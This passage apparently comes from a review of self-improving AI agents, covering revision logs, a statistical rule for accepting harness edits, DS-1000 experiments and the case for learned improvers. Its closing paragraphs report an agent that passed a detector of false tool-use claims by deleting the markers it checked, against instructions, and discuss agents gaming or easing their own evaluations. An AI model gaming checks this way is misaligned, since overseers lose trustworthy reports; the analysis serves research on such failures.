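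The logs record between 2 and 22 revisions per task, with a median of 11. Some of these corrected the agent's earlier mistakes. In one contest problem, a survival rule was reversed and kept the five weakest candidates. Organon found the error and restored a discarded candidate, which became an ancestor of the winner. In another, the agent increased the number of helpers from five to eight, measured a fall from 0.269 to 0.205 candidates per minute, and returned to five.

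The agent also revised how it represented solutions. While packing 26 circles into a square, it found that programs with a time limit did not always reproduce their best arrangement, so it began to store the arrangement itself as a list of numbers. This ended a run of 17 attempts without progress and raised the sum of the radii from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

These logs record what changed and what happened next, but not what would have happened without the revisions. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 candidates, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even if the revisions had done nothing. Ahmed and colleagues recommend repeated runs and controlled tests to measure the effect of each revision. For example, they could copy the search just before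 a revision, continue one copy with the change and one without it, and repeat this many times.

### When is an edit safe to keep?

A research archive can hold thousands of bad agents without harming anyone, but a company must choose one version to offer users. Fixing some failures may make the agent fail on tasks it used to complete. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a condition under which an edit to the harness raises the agent's average reward despite such losses.

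The theory assumes a fixed language model, a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for each task, and a fixed distribution of tasks from users. It divides these tasks according to whether the current agent fails or succeeds. Let Z be the failure rate. Let L be the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in average reward, and D the average size of the change on the other tasks, counting both gains and losses. Then

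gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

This holds because, at worst, every change on the previously successful tasks is a loss. Suppose an agent fails on 30% of tasks, and an edit lets it solve a fifth of those. L is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If rewards on the other 70% of tasks change by 0.05 on average, the loss is at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The edit therefore raises the average reward by at least 0.025.

In practice, the agent's developers must estimate these numbers from a sample. The main validation rule is also called Two-Gate, but its tests differ from those of the Two-Gate rule for limiting a learner's capacity. It requires a large enough gain on failed tasks and a small enough change on the others. It then subtracts the possible measurement errors and accepts the edit only if the result is still positive.

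Suppose the developers set the two thresholds at 0.06 and 0.05, and that each of the three estimates could be wrong by 0.02. The guaranteed gain is then

0.06 − 0.02 − (0.7 + 0.02)(0.05 + 0.02) = −0.0104

The rule rejects the edit, although its true effect is positive. The theorem guarantees that the rule will rarely make the opposite mistake of adopting an edit whose true gain is below the calculated minimum. The developers set the limit on the probability of this mistake. If these limits add up to 5% over a series of edits, then with 95% probability the agent's total gain is at least the sum of the calculated minimums for the adopted edits. The developers need fresh data after each adoption, because the new agent will fail in different ways from the old one.

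This rule eventually blocks progress, as does a rule that requires a minimum gain from every edit. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and the developers allow a change of 0.05 on those tasks. The rule then subtracts 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 from a gain of at most 0.05, which leaves only 0.0025 to cover measurement error. An alternative rule subtracts the losses that the developers measure instead of the largest change they allow, so it can still accept an edit that causes little harm.

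Even with better rules, confirming an improvement takes test runs. Another theorem gives a lower bound on how many are needed in the worst case. The bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the agent's average reward and the maximum, so halving the gap doubles the bound. The bound can be very low, at two runs for a failure rate of 0.2 and a gap of 0.01, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of runs grows than for planning an experiment.

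The researchers tested the theory on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating edits produced 96 proposals each. The validation rule used 48 tasks for each of four starting conditions and accepted only 2 of the 288 proposals. The researchers then ran the agents repeatedly on separate tasks and averaged the results. By that measure, between 26% and 39% of each method's proposals met the target.

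This suggests that the validation rule was rejecting useful edits because it had too little data, though many of those average results may have been due to chance. The researchers examined three rejected proposals that had strong initial evidence, and further runs confirmed that one of them met the target. Its contribution on failed tasks was initially estimated at 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the lower end of the margin of error was 0.038.

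The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on no more than 60 tasks. With so few tasks, a rule as strict as the one in the DS-1000 test would probably have rejected nearly every edit, including some that led to its best agent. Its looser rule works because an archive keeps the old agents and a bad edit affects no users. Developers can explore with a loose rule and apply a strict one to the version they release.

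### Does lasting improvement need a learned improver?

Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar (2025) defended the more ambitious approach in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*. They argue that an agent needs to learn three things: what it can and cannot do, what to learn next and how, and whether its way of learning is working. Most existing agents rely on fixed procedures designed by people for these jobs.

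Liu and van der Schaar argue that a fixed learning procedure suits the tasks and abilities its designers had in mind. As the agent gets better or moves to new tasks, the procedure may choose lessons that are too easy or look for the wrong kind of mistake. Engineers could add another fixed procedure to improve the first, but it would have the same weakness. To keep improving in many settings, an agent must therefore learn to revise the procedure itself. Liu and van der Schaar also discuss how people and agents could share these jobs, and do not claim that people should give up all control.

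The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* is good evidence for part of this argument, because the learned improver could produce a working grader in 50 rounds and the initial one could not. AM also fits the argument, since its fixed heuristics became less useful as its concepts changed. But neither case shows that a learned improver is necessary. The improver that people had customised for paper decisions and robot rewards did about as well as the learned one, and engineers can keep customising improvers as long as they have the time.

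The computation needed to learn an improver is often a reason to prefer the fixed one. In *Hyperagents*, the learned improver took 100 rounds on the first two tasks, then reached 0.630 on mathematics grading after another 50. The system reached 0.610 on mathematics grading in 200 rounds when it started from scratch. A developer who needs only the grader would therefore save at most 50 rounds by learning the improver first, and none if the run from scratch had come close to its final score by round 150. The learned improver is more worthwhile if the developer also needs agents for the first two tasks or can use the improver on many later ones.

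A learned improver also has more ways to exploit the acceptance test. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from falsely claiming that it had used tools. A detector checked the agent's records for certain markers. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had exploited its score in much the same way.

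Under Liu and van der Schaar's proposal, this is harder to prevent if the agent also learns to judge its own progress, because it could then make the test easier, just as the hospital robot might lower its own threshold. The agents in *Hyperagents* and Organon could not edit the test, but an agent can still find weaknesses in such a test. Zhang and colleagues hid the final test tasks from their agents but acknowledged that the agents could still game the training tasks. They also reported early experiments in which the agents could change how the system selects parents, but left changes to the evaluation for future work.
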